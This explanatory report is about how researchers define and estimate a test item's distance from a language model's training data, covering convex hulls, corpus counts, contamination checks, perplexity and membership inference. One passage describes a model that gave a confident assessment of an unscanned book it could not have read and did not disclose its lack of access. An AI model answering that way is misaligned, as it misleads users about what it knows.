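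People averaged 71% correct, about the same as the best open-weight model. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, and their errors were less like people's. Across problem types, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly one model, Gemma 4 12B, favored the right answer. Much the same items were also easy or hard across models, so performance that looked patchy in one model was predictable from the others.

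People repeated their errors too. When a second group of 70 people saw some problems again later in the session, their accuracy on the two showings correlated at 0.60, so guessing can't fully explain their errors. Studdiford and Lupyan did not measure distance from any model's training data, but they found that human answers still predicted the models' accuracy after controlling for how common the word sequences were and how surprising the text was to GPT-2, an early language model. Rare wording alone is unlikely to explain the shared pattern.

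Some of the patchiness probably comes from the test items themselves. When the coffee was on the table and the stove was on, 79% of people chose the expected answer, that the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1% chose the expected answer when stew replaced the coffee. Random guessing would have matched the expected answer 50% of the time, so nearly everyone must have understood the stew problem differently from the answer key, perhaps assuming that Ali was cooking the stew. Testers can give the items to people first to find such cases and avoid counting them as erratic model failures.

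## Defining distance from the training distribution

A test item can be far from the training data by one definition and close by another, so a result about "far" items means little unless the tester states the definition. Kimuya and colleagues used a geometric boundary, the convex hull, which is precise but a poor guide to which items a model will get wrong.

### The convex hull

To use this definition, a researcher first represents each training example as a list of numbers, which makes it a point in space. With two numbers per example, the points are like nails in a board, and the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. In general, the hull contains every weighted average of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

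$$\text{hull} = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i = 1 \Big\}.$$

A model interpolates when a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training points and extrapolates when it lies outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that with more than about 100 dimensions, practically every new point lies outside. A point is outside if it lies beyond all the training points in some direction, and each added dimension provides more directions. Points also concentrate near the surface as the number of dimensions increases. The outer 5% of the radius contains about 10% of a disc's area but 99.4% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume.

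Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball. As they state it, a new point will probably fall inside the hull of the training points only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ of them, which is about $10^{13}$ for 100 dimensions. That number is far too low, because the theorem, from Bárány and Füredi's *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988), is about the event that none of the points lies inside the hull of the others. For a single new point, *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that the required number grows roughly as $d^{(d+1)/2}$, or about $10^{101}$ for 100 dimensions. The correction matters because some training corpora contain more than $10^{13}$ tokens, but none will ever contain $10^{101}$.

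Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and picked random subsets of its 512 internal features. With 10 features, 90% of the ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. These were ordinary test images, which such networks classify well. Krueger and colleagues had already noted in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) that with high-dimensional data, a model must extrapolate in this sense even when the test examples come from the same source as the training examples.

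Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that counting features overstates how many dimensions a network uses. Suppose two neurons respond to the same quantity, each with a bell-shaped curve. As the quantity changes, the pair of responses traces a curved path in a plane. A test value halfway between two training values is inside their hull on the original line. But its point on the curved path lies off the straight segment joining the two training points, so it is outside their hull.

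To find the number of dimensions in use, Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, then passed the 128 activations of the last hidden layer through a bottleneck. Eight dimensions, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the network's accuracy, and in those spaces nearly all the test images lay inside the hull. With 16 dimensions only about half did, which allowed a comparison of errors inside and outside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image predicted errors better than hull membership did.

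These networks were small and had only ten categories to tell apart. A language model probably needs many more dimensions, so most of its test points may well lie outside the hull. But both sides agree that whether a point lies inside the hull is a poor guide to whether the model will handle it well, and this result matters more for the conjecture.

The word "extrapolation" is therefore of little use on its own. Nearly every input requires extrapolation in a network's full set of features, but hardly any may in a compressed space. Cao (2025), in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*, applies the word to any output that goes beyond the training data, including both a new poem and an invented citation. When Schröder and colleagues write of extrapolation far beyond the training data, a tester can check only how far, and needs a measure of distance to do so. Kimuya and colleagues' hull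 condition can't mark the limit of what models can do, because models succeed on many items that meet it.

### Five measures that a tester can use

The most direct measure is how improbable the input is under the training distribution $p$. For an input $x$ of $n$ tokens, this is

$$d_{\text{input}}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\log p(x).$$

Dividing by $n$ keeps long texts from counting as far merely because they are long. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so testers usually substitute a language model's estimate. Researchers who train their own model can avoid this problem. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors. If a model is trained only on these stories, its training distribution would essentially never produce a story with typing errors, and the share of misspelt words determines how far away such a story is.

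Another approach is to find the training example most similar to the item. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers $e(x)$, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance to the nearest example in the training set $T$ is then

$$d_{\text{near}}(x) = 1 - \max_{t \in T} \cos\big(e(x), e(t)\big),$$

which is 0 for an exact copy. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, computed the cosine against all 365 million documents in C4, a public collection of web text. The weakness of this measure is that it compares texts and ignores what the model has to do with them. Yauney and colleagues asked a model whether forum posts came from a cycling forum or one on theoretical computer science, and then whether the same posts dated from before or after noon. The model did well on the English posts in the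 first task and no better than chance in the second, although the posts were equally close to the training data in both.

Task frequency addresses this weakness. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, define it as the chance that a randomly chosen text illustrates the task:

$$f(\text{task}) = \frac{\text{number of training documents that illustrate the task}}{\text{number of training documents}}.$$

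Documents rarely label the tasks they contain, so McCoy and colleagues counted phrases people use to mention a task. In C4, "in alphabetical order" occurs 95,492 times and "in reverse alphabetical order" 629 times, which suggests that alphabetical sorting is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical sorting. The estimate is rough, since people often sort alphabetically without mentioning it.

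The frequency of the answer can matter separately. By Bayes' rule, the most probable answer $y$ to an input $x$ is the one that maximises $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$. If only one answer fits the input, exact estimates would set $P(x \mid y)$ to zero for every other answer, and the frequency of the right one would make no difference. But McCoy and colleagues point out that a trained model's estimates are never that exact, so several answers keep some probability and the common ones have an advantage. The corresponding distance is $-\log P(y)$, the improbability of the answer on its own. By this measure, 29 is a more distant answer than 30, because 30 occurs much more often in text. Replacing $P(y)$ with the probability that the tested model gives to the right answer after the question would come close to measuring whether the model gets the question right, which would make the accuracy claim true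 almost by definition.

Lastly, an item can combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Keysers and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. They measure how much the training and test sets differ by

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of atom or compound $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ is its share in the test set. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for atoms. For compounds, researchers use 0.1, because, as *Subword Segmental Machine Translation* (2023) explains, it matters more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how closely the frequencies match. Suppose a test set contains a single compound that makes up 1% of the training set. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the divergence is $1 - 0.01^{0.1} \approx 0.37$, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 0.90. If the compound never occurs in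 training, the divergence is 1 in both cases. A good test of new combinations has a high compound divergence and an atom divergence close to zero.

However, high compound divergence does not always make a test harder. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with compound divergence in a series of 24 datasets, with an average correlation of 0.94. Divergence can be larger simply because the training set covers a broader range than the test set. For a single item, a tester can use a simpler method and count the training texts that contain each part, then those that contain all the parts together.

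These definitions can give different results in practice as well as in principle. Yauney and colleagues compared five measures across about 15 benchmark tasks, including differences in word-pair frequencies, similarity to the nearest document and the probability of the input. No two were significantly correlated, though with so few tasks only a strong correlation would have been significant. They also doubt that similarity explains much of the variation in performance on common benchmarks. *LMD3* (2024) argues instead that the training data can explain a significant part of that variation, given the right measure. A tester who finds no effect of distance may therefore just have chosen the wrong definition.

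### One item on every measure

One of McCoy and colleagues' test items uses a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The model has to decode "Ygnn, kh vjga fqp'v eqog, uq dg kv" by moving each letter back two places, which gives "Well, if they don't come, so be it". This cipher, rot-2, is rare. Rot-13, which shifts letters by 13 places, is about 60 times as common in web text because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

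| Measure | Where the rot-2 item falls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Outside | Nearly every item is outside when there are many dimensions |
| Probability of the input | Far | Enciphered text is rare |
| Nearest training example | Probably close | Web pages that explain shift ciphers use similar wording |
| Task frequency | Far | Few texts mention a shift of two |
| Answer frequency | Close | The answer is an ordinary English sentence |
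| New combination | Close in its parts, far as a whole | Shift ciphers and counting back two places are familiar, but rarely occur together |

A tester could therefore classify this item as near or far and defend either choice. Changing the shift to 13 would mainly change the task frequency, and scrambling the words of the answer would mainly change the answer frequency. GPT-4 decoded less accurately when either frequency was low. The task frequency is also estimated from counts in web text, so the estimate would change if the developer had included rot-2 exercises in post-training.

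### Unseen items can be close

An item is unseen if the training data do not contain it, but an unseen item can still be close to the data. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a corpus may well lack a particular sum. A missing sum is still close to the data, because the task is common, the digits are familiar, and the corpus contains many similar sums. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found 17 of them, or 0.8%. GPT-3 answered 80.2% of its three-digit additions correctly, so it can have memorised only a small part of the answers in the form they searched for.

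Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, ran a similar check on a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. A search of 2.6 million public post-training records found 76 of 98 different two-digit sums, one of 98 four-digit sums (9999 + 1) and none of 98 six-digit sums. Reasoning step by step, the fully trained model got 93.1% of 291 sums right. Even if all of its roughly 20 errors were among the 163 sums with four or six digits, it got about 88% of those right.

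That percentage overstates the model's performance, because it leaves out 93 longer sums for which the model failed to finish at least one of two responses, one with reasoning and one without. The model may have failed on those because longer sums need more steps, not because they were absent from the data. The search also did not cover the pretraining data, which may contain some of the sums. Still, the model could evidently do many sums it had not practised in post-training.

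Conversely, an example can appear in the training data even though its task or answer is rare there. This is true of a rot-2 message that occurs once in the data, because the task is still rare, and of a birthday that appears only once, as in Kalai and colleagues' argument, because the answer is rare.

### Matching the definition to the claim

The definition also affects which errors a tester should expect. If the right answer is rare and a common answer fits almost as well, the model will probably lean towards the common one, by McCoy and colleagues' argument, and perhaps give the same wrong answer every time. If the task is rare, the model may have only a vague estimate of which answers fit, and its attempts could differ more. A test of the scatter claim should vary the task frequency while keeping the answers equally common, or the two effects may cancel out.

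| Version of the conjecture | Definition that suits it |
|---|---|
| Models generalise only to similar token sequences, as Schröder and colleagues argue | Probability of the input; an embedding based on meaning would measure the wrong kind of similarity |
| Models fail when they have seen no example with similar content | Distance to the nearest training example |
| Models fail, or become inconsistent, on tasks they have rarely practised | Task frequency, including post-training data where possible |
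| Models fail when the correct answer is unusual, as with birthdays | Answer frequency |
| Models fail to connect familiar facts, as they may in the car-wash question | New combinations of familiar parts |
| Performance collapses beyond a boundary, as Kimuya and colleagues predict | Any of these five measures, with items at many distances; the convex hull is unsuitable |

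## Estimating distance from public records

People outside the developer can't search a closed model's training data, but they can search a large public collection of web text and assume that the two are alike. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) describes open collections such as Dolma, DCLM and FineWeb as "some proxy" for the undisclosed data of frontier models. A collection used this way is a stand-in corpus. Because an item's distance from the training data is estimated without using the model, the model's failure on that item can't affect the estimate.

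### Counting in a stand-in corpus

The tester first chooses a corpus. Anyone can use the online tool infini-gram to search corpora such as C4, which has 198 billion tokens, and DCLM-baseline, which has 4.3 trillion, according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*. A larger corpus gives better estimates for rare phrases. The corpus should also predate the model's training cutoff, since the model can't have learned from later text.

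Reading trillions of tokens for every phrase would take far too long, so the corpus needs an index. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the six-word corpus "to be or not to be", the sorted list is:

1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

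The entries that begin with "to be" are next to each other, at 5 and 6. To count a phrase, the program finds its first and last entries, which takes few steps because the list is sorted. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and the index takes up about 10 terabytes. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later version, shrinks the index to 44% of the size of the text, but its searches are slower. It covers several recent snapshots from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages.

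Next, the tester decides what to count. For a task, the tester can count the phrases people use to mention it, as McCoy and colleagues did for alphabetical sorting. For a factual question, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. Counting the pair matters most for rare facts. When a pair appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either name alone no longer correlated with models' accuracy. Pair counts are still noisy. When Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

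The last step is to take logarithms, because a few items are extremely common and most are rare. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found this pattern in the counts for 215 countries and territories, after adding up variant names such as "U.S.A." and "United States". On the raw scale, a handful of very common items would dominate any analysis. If a phrase $x$ occurs $c(x)$ times in a corpus of $N$ tokens, a suitable distance is

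$$d_{\text{count}}(x) = \log_{10}\frac{N}{c(x)+1}.$$

Each additional unit of distance means the phrase is about ten times rarer, and the 1 keeps the distance finite when the count is zero. With McCoy and colleagues' counts from C4, the distance is 6.3 for "in alphabetical order" and 8.5 for "in reverse alphabetical order".

Dividing counts by corpus size matters when a tester compares corpora. The phrase "University of Washington" occurs 2.35 million times in RedPajama and, according to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, 3.20 million times in DCLM-baseline. But DCLM-baseline is about three times as large, so the phrase is less than half as common there.

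A phrase with a count of zero in a public corpus may still appear in a model's training data. If a phrase is missing from C4's 198 billion tokens, its true rate could, on statistical grounds alone, be up to about 3 in 198 billion, with 95% confidence. A training set of 15 trillion tokens could therefore contain it more than 200 times. A zero can also result from a technical failure, because an index that is down returns nothing. To detect this, Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, began every batch of searches with a sentence known to be in the corpus. In searches for two terms together, infini-gram checks only a sample of the documents that contain a very common term, so it can return zero for pairs as ordinary as "birds" and "oil".

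### How well counts agree between corpora

We have little reason to expect a public corpus to match a secret one in what is common unless public corpora match each other. Several groups have measured how closely they do. Kandpal and colleagues compared their document counts across five corpora. Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024), in *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, compared the number of Google search results for a name with its count in known training corpora. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, compared counts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with counts from Dolma. Nik Khah counted exact copies of 747 sentences from six classic novels in two corpora. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when the items are in the same order in both sources and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

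| Items | Sources compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer pairs (Kandpal and colleagues) | Five corpora, two at a time | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| Names and descriptions (Deshmukh and colleagues) | Google results and C4, the Pile, RedPajama or Dolma | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Names and descriptions (Deshmukh and colleagues) | Google results and BookCorpus, a small corpus of books | 0.58 |
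| Names (He and colleagues) | Wikidata and Dolma | 0.26 |
| Exact sentences (Nik Khah) | The OLMo-2 corpus and the Pile | 0.15 |

The high and low figures are compatible. Deshmukh and colleagues' items run from "the film" to "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force", and any large corpus will rank those in the same order by frequency. Nik Khah's sentences all come from famous books and typically appear tens of times each, so their order depends on how many editions of each book a corpus contains. A typical sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in the OLMo-2 corpus and ten times in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared five times in OLMo-2 and fourteen in the Pile.

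Counts can separate common items from rare ones but can't rank items of similar frequency. The ratio between Nik Khah's two counts was 27 times larger at the ninetieth percentile than at the tenth. A tester who counts whole sentences should aim for near and far groups whose counts differ by a factor of at least 100, and repeat the count in a second corpus.

Whether an item appears depends even more on the corpus. Xu and colleagues searched for the passages of SQuAD, a reading test, and counted a passage as present if at least 80% of its 50-character pieces occurred somewhere in the corpus. They found 2.7% of the passages in the January 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and 33.0% in the February snapshot.

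All of these figures compare public sources with each other. Many public corpora draw on Common Crawl, so they may match each other more closely than they match a developer's private mix. The best evidence that public counts are also useful for models trained on private data comes from He and colleagues, who used Dolma counts to predict the behaviour of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, whose training data are undisclosed. They asked the models whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, then whether Raul has a sibling named Diego, and did the same for thousands of other pairs. Like the OLMo models trained on Dolma, both models confirmed a fact more often when the more common name came first. The effect was clear when one name occurred over 100,000 times and the other under 1,000, much weaker when the rarer name occurred 10,000 to 100,000 times, and almost absent when both occurred over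 100,000 times. This again supports using counts only for broad groups. The Llama and Qwen models tested are small and date from 2024.

### Searching by meaning

Counting exact word matches misses paraphrases. In code, renaming the variables is enough to break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that after such renaming, exact-match search did poorly at finding the source of code fragments longer than 15 tokens.

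A search by embedding can find paraphrases. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, did this for the full pretraining data of SmolLM, a family of small open-data models. They measured how new the models' outputs were, but the same steps work for test items:

1. Cut the corpus into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and compute an embedding for each.
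2. Retrieve the 100 chunks whose embeddings are closest to the item's.
3. Score those 100 again with a slower and more precise model, and keep the highest score.
4. Divide it by the median score of human-written texts of the same kind and length that are not in the corpus.

The last step is needed because raw similarity depends on a text's length and subject, and because retrieval programs favour short documents. After the division, a score of 1 means the item resembles the corpus about as much as ordinary new writing does, and a lower score means it is further from it.

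The chunks and index took about 20 terabytes, so few testers will build their own, but Davydov and colleagues released theirs. Like any nearest-neighbour measure, the method compares texts rather than the tasks they pose. A question that reverses a familiar puzzle will therefore look close, because its nearest neighbour will be the original puzzle.

### Cruder substitutes

Some testers use records that aren't text corpora. Search result counts are the easiest to get, and Deshmukh and colleagues' comparison supports using them for names. They got similar correlations when they limited the search to pages from before 2018 or before 2024, so the date hardly matters for most names, but it will matter for anything that became well known after the model's cutoff. Search engines also round and estimate their totals, so small differences between them are meaningless.

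For programming languages, testers can count public code repositories, though a repository may hold ten lines or a million. Views of encyclopedia articles measure how many people look something up, which is only loosely related to how much people have written about it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) note in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* that a death, an election or a film release can also change a page's views tenfold overnight, so a tester should average over a year or more before the cutoff. The weak result for Wikidata in the table suggests that a convenient measure of fame may not work well.

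### What public text leaves out

Even a perfect search of the public web would miss part of what a developer uses, and developers also change the mix.

| Difference from the real training data | Likely error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Licensed books, news archives and private text are missing | Items look further away than they are |
| Synthetic text, written by other models, is missing | Items look further away than they are |
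| Post-training tasks are missing | Items look further away, especially tasks with checkable answers |
| Exact searches miss paraphrases and translations | Items look further away than they are |
| The developer repeats favoured sources | Items from those sources look further away than they are |
| The developer removes duplicates and low-quality pages | Widely copied items look closer than they are |

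Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but used less than half of their Common Crawl text, so a sentence from Wikipedia appeared in training about eight times as often, on average, as one from the crawl.

Most of the errors in the table make an item look less familiar than it is. A high count is thus fairly good evidence that an item is familiar, while a low count is weak evidence that it is unfamiliar. This makes the conjecture harder to test, because it is mainly about unfamiliar items. If some items labelled "far" are really close, the two groups will look more alike than they are, and a real effect of distance will look smaller or disappear.

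Post-training tasks are the most serious gap in the public records, but a tool for open-data models gives some idea of what they contain. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a reply from an OLMo model, finds the longest pieces of it that occur word for word in the model's training data, and shows the documents that contain the rarest pieces. The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens, of which only 1.6 billion come from post-training. Yet when a model correctly solved a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the tool found one line of the calculation, $\binom{10}{4} = 210$, in the post-training data. Liu and colleagues caution that the match doesn't prove the model learned the step there. But a search of web text alone would not have covered those data, and web text is all a tester has for a closed model.

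### Items the model cannot have seen

A tester can avoid some of this uncertainty by using items that cannot have been in the training data. Hullman and colleagues recommend material that was demonstrably produced after the training cutoff. Privately written questions and sources that nobody has digitised also work.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 400 problems that programming contest websites had published between May 2023 and May 2024. It recorded each problem's publication date, so a model's results could be compared on problems from before and after its training. On problems from the site LeetCode, the success rate of a DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters fell from about 60% for May 2023 to about 0% for September 2023, close to when the model was released. GPT-4's results were much steadier from month to month. Each month has few problems, but a drop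 this large suggests that the DeepSeek model had trained on the earlier ones.

A search of public text can miss material that was published online. Xu and colleagues searched web snapshots from early 2025 for 880 LiveCodeBench problems and found none, although the contest sites had published them. The crawler may never have reached those pages, or small differences in formatting may have prevented matches.

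*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, describes GSM1k, a privately written set of 1,205 school mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models had seen the problems in GSM8K, a public set, so they paid people to write new ones without help from language models. They matched the two sets in the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people could solve. The worst-affected models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to show a larger drop. By 2025, Xu and colleagues could find up to 74.2% of GSM8K in web crawls.

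For the models of 2026, the clearest evidence comes from FrontierMath, a set of hard problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and kept largely unpublished. Leading models solved under 2% of them when the set appeared in November 2024. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached 94% by September 2026. Strong models evidently no longer fail just because a problem is new to them. However, OpenAI funded the set and received access to most of the original problems. Even when questions are written privately, a model's developer may have a copy, and a tester who sends questions to a closed model gives its provider one.

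Undigitised books can provide text that predates a model's training cutoff but is probably absent from its training data. Derek Winterbottom's *Doctor Fry*, a biography of a headmaster, was published in 1977 in an edition of 2,000 copies and has apparently never been scanned. A reader of the book asked GPT-5.6 Sol for its opinion of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities. The answer called the description "slightly generous" and explained the author's motives, but it bore no relation to the text and did not disclose that the model had no access to the book. The answers were much the same at every reasoning setting, which suggests a consistent rather than erratic failure, though one question is limited evidence.

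The example also shows two ways such a test can go wrong. First, the model searched the web and found Fry in an old school register, so a tester who wants to measure what the model learned in training has to turn search off. Second, nobody can work out the contents of a book they haven't read. A question that can't be answered without its source can test whether a model admits ignorance, but not how well it extrapolates. Testing the accuracy claim requires questions that are new but still solvable.

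Material from after a model's cutoff may repeat older text, as a news story about an anniversary does. To check for this, the tester can search for an item's key phrases in text from before the cutoff. Infini-News' *API v2* describes a news search that can restrict results to a range of years. Developers may also add post-training data newer than the pretraining text, so a model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff.

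### Why a new item may still be close

These precautions can establish that an item is new, but not how far it is from the training data, as the missing three-digit sums showed. A larger example comes from Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who tested programs that forecast series of numbers, such as temperatures or exchange rates. These programs are not language models, but they too learn from large collections of past data. Every value to be forecast dated from 2026, after all the programs had been released, so none could have memorised it.

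The pretrained programs did best on Wikipedia page views, where the best one's error was 28% below the best classical method's. Page views make up most of the training data of one family of programs, TimesFM. On those series, TimesFM beat a rival family by 0.53 places in the average ranking, compared with 0.09 places on everything else. Both families forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the series can't explain the difference. The study shows that a test set can be entirely new and still come from a source that one competitor was trained on, though it does not prove that the training data caused TimesFM's advantage.

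A tester therefore needs both methods. Using only new items rules out memorised answers, and the tester can then sort those items into near and far by counting or searching for related material in older public text. A contest problem from last week would count as near if thousands of older documents mention the same technique, and as far if hardly any do.

### The mathematics of 2026

Recent mathematics is the hardest case for anyone who equates "new" with "far". In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If $u(n)$ is the largest possible number, he conjectured that for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

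$$u(n) < n^{1+\varepsilon} \quad \text{once } n \text{ is large enough.}$$

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. The Decoder reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Nobody had known the answer before, so no corpus contained it.

The result was arguably far from the training data. Measured by answer frequency, it was as far as possible, and texts on the problem repeat Erdős's conjecture, which the result contradicts. A model that favoured common answers would have tried to prove the conjecture and failed. Blind search cannot explain all such results either. In July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called the counterexample extremely quick to verify but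 highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

The opposite argument is that these models recombined familiar methods. The unit distance problem is famous, so its statement is close to the training data. A proof also has to use steps that mathematicians accept, and textbooks and papers are full of such steps. Developers can train models on huge numbers of mathematical problems with checkable answers, which would make searching for a proof familiar too. Some results clearly built on earlier research. When OpenAI released a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory in October, a committee of experts accepted it but objected that it did not properly credit the human work it rested on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

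The first argument is based on the answer and the second on the parts of the proof. A measure of how rarely those parts had appeared together could connect the two arguments. Mathematicians could estimate this for a published proof by searching earlier literature for papers that use its main methods together. They would still have no access to OpenAI's post-training data.

On either reading, the results count against a strong form of the accuracy claim. If the disproof was far from the training data, then models do not always fail far from their data. If it was a recombination, then a model can combine familiar parts into answers that no human had found, and a tester can't call an item out of reach just because its answer is missing from the data.

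Published successes don't test the claim that a model's answers scatter far from its training data, because the public doesn't see the failed attempts. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to find the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that it published in September, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). A proof checker can pick one correct proof out of any number of wrong ones, so a model could produce such a result even if most of its attempts disagreed with each other.

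## Estimating distance from the model's own outputs and activations

Searches of public text miss data that developers keep private, including much of the post-training data. The finished model reflects all of its training, so a tester can instead use the probabilities it assigns to a text, or its activations, to estimate how close the text is to the training data. The drawback is that the estimate comes from the same model whose failures it is supposed to explain.

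### Log-probabilities

A language model gives each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Let $\ell_t$ be the logarithm of that probability for token $t$. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens, the average log-probability is

$$s(x) = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_T}{T}.$$

With the sign reversed, this is the earlier measure of an input's improbability, as the tested model estimates it. Perplexity puts the same quantity on a scale that is easier to read:

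$$\text{PPL}(x) = e^{-s(x)}.$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −2.30 and −3.91, which average −2.07, so the perplexity is about 8. A model choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step would have the same perplexity.

Perplexity also depends on things that have little to do with training. A line that repeats one word fifty times has a low perplexity even if no training text contains it. A page of telephone numbers has a high one, however many such pages the model has trained on. To correct for this, a tester can compare the tested model $M$ with a reference model $R$:

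$$r(x) = s_M(x) - s_R(x).$$

If the reference model gives the same four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.0025, its average log-probability is −2.77 and $r$ is 0.69. The tested model gives each token about twice the probability, on average. A larger model predicts nearly all text better, so the tester should subtract the usual gap between the two models on ordinary text. If the models split text into different tokens, the tester should divide each model's total log-probability by the number of characters instead of tokens.

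The comparison helps only where the two models' training data differ. If neither model has trained on rot-2 messages, both will assign such a message low probability, and $r$ will be near zero even though the message is far from both models' data. A high $r$ is evidence that the tested model's training data covers a text better than the reference model's does, but an $r$ near zero can occur at any distance from the training data.

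Scoring an item's question is safer than scoring its answer, which would be nearly circular. But the question's wording may be familiar even when the task is not, as when a model had to tell whether forum posts were written before or after noon. With an open-weight model, the version from before post-training is usually better for scoring questions, because post-training teaches a model to write replies rather than predict questions.

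### Membership inference

Researchers have mostly developed these scores for a different purpose, membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The guess is "yes" if the score passes some threshold. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside the training data. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

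The best-known score is Min-K% Prob. It averages only the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities:

$$s_{\text{Min-}K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_K|}\sum_{t \in S_K} \ell_t,$$

where $S_K$ is the set of those tokens. The idea is that a new text usually contains a few very surprising words, while a model that has trained on a text will have learned to expect even those. Researchers commonly set K to 20. For the four-token sentence above, K = 25 would keep only the last token, for a score of −3.91. A variant, Min-K%++, also compares each token's log-probability with the mean and spread for all the tokens that could have come next, so it needs the model's full distribution at each step.

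In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran controlled tests of several such scores on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile. In most settings, the scores barely beat chance. The researchers explained that the models had made only a few passes over a very large dataset, so no single text had much effect, and that the boundary between texts inside and outside the data is inherently fuzzy.

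Hayes and Shumailov (2025) tested a stronger method in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many reference models, with up to a billion parameters, on text from C4. Their method beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, and no outsider could afford to do the same for a frontier model. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference still works if the tester pools evidence from many documents.

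Results from 2026 are similar. *CheckMIABench* (2026) used the order in which Pythia models processed their training data to compare random texts from before and after step 97,000 of a model's training. It tested the model as it was at that step, so the two groups should differ only in whether the model had trained on them. Existing methods had limited success in telling the groups apart. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) extended such controlled tests to post-training data. The best method reached an AUC of 0.68, and curated mathematical text was much easier to detect than anything else.

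### Why earlier results looked better

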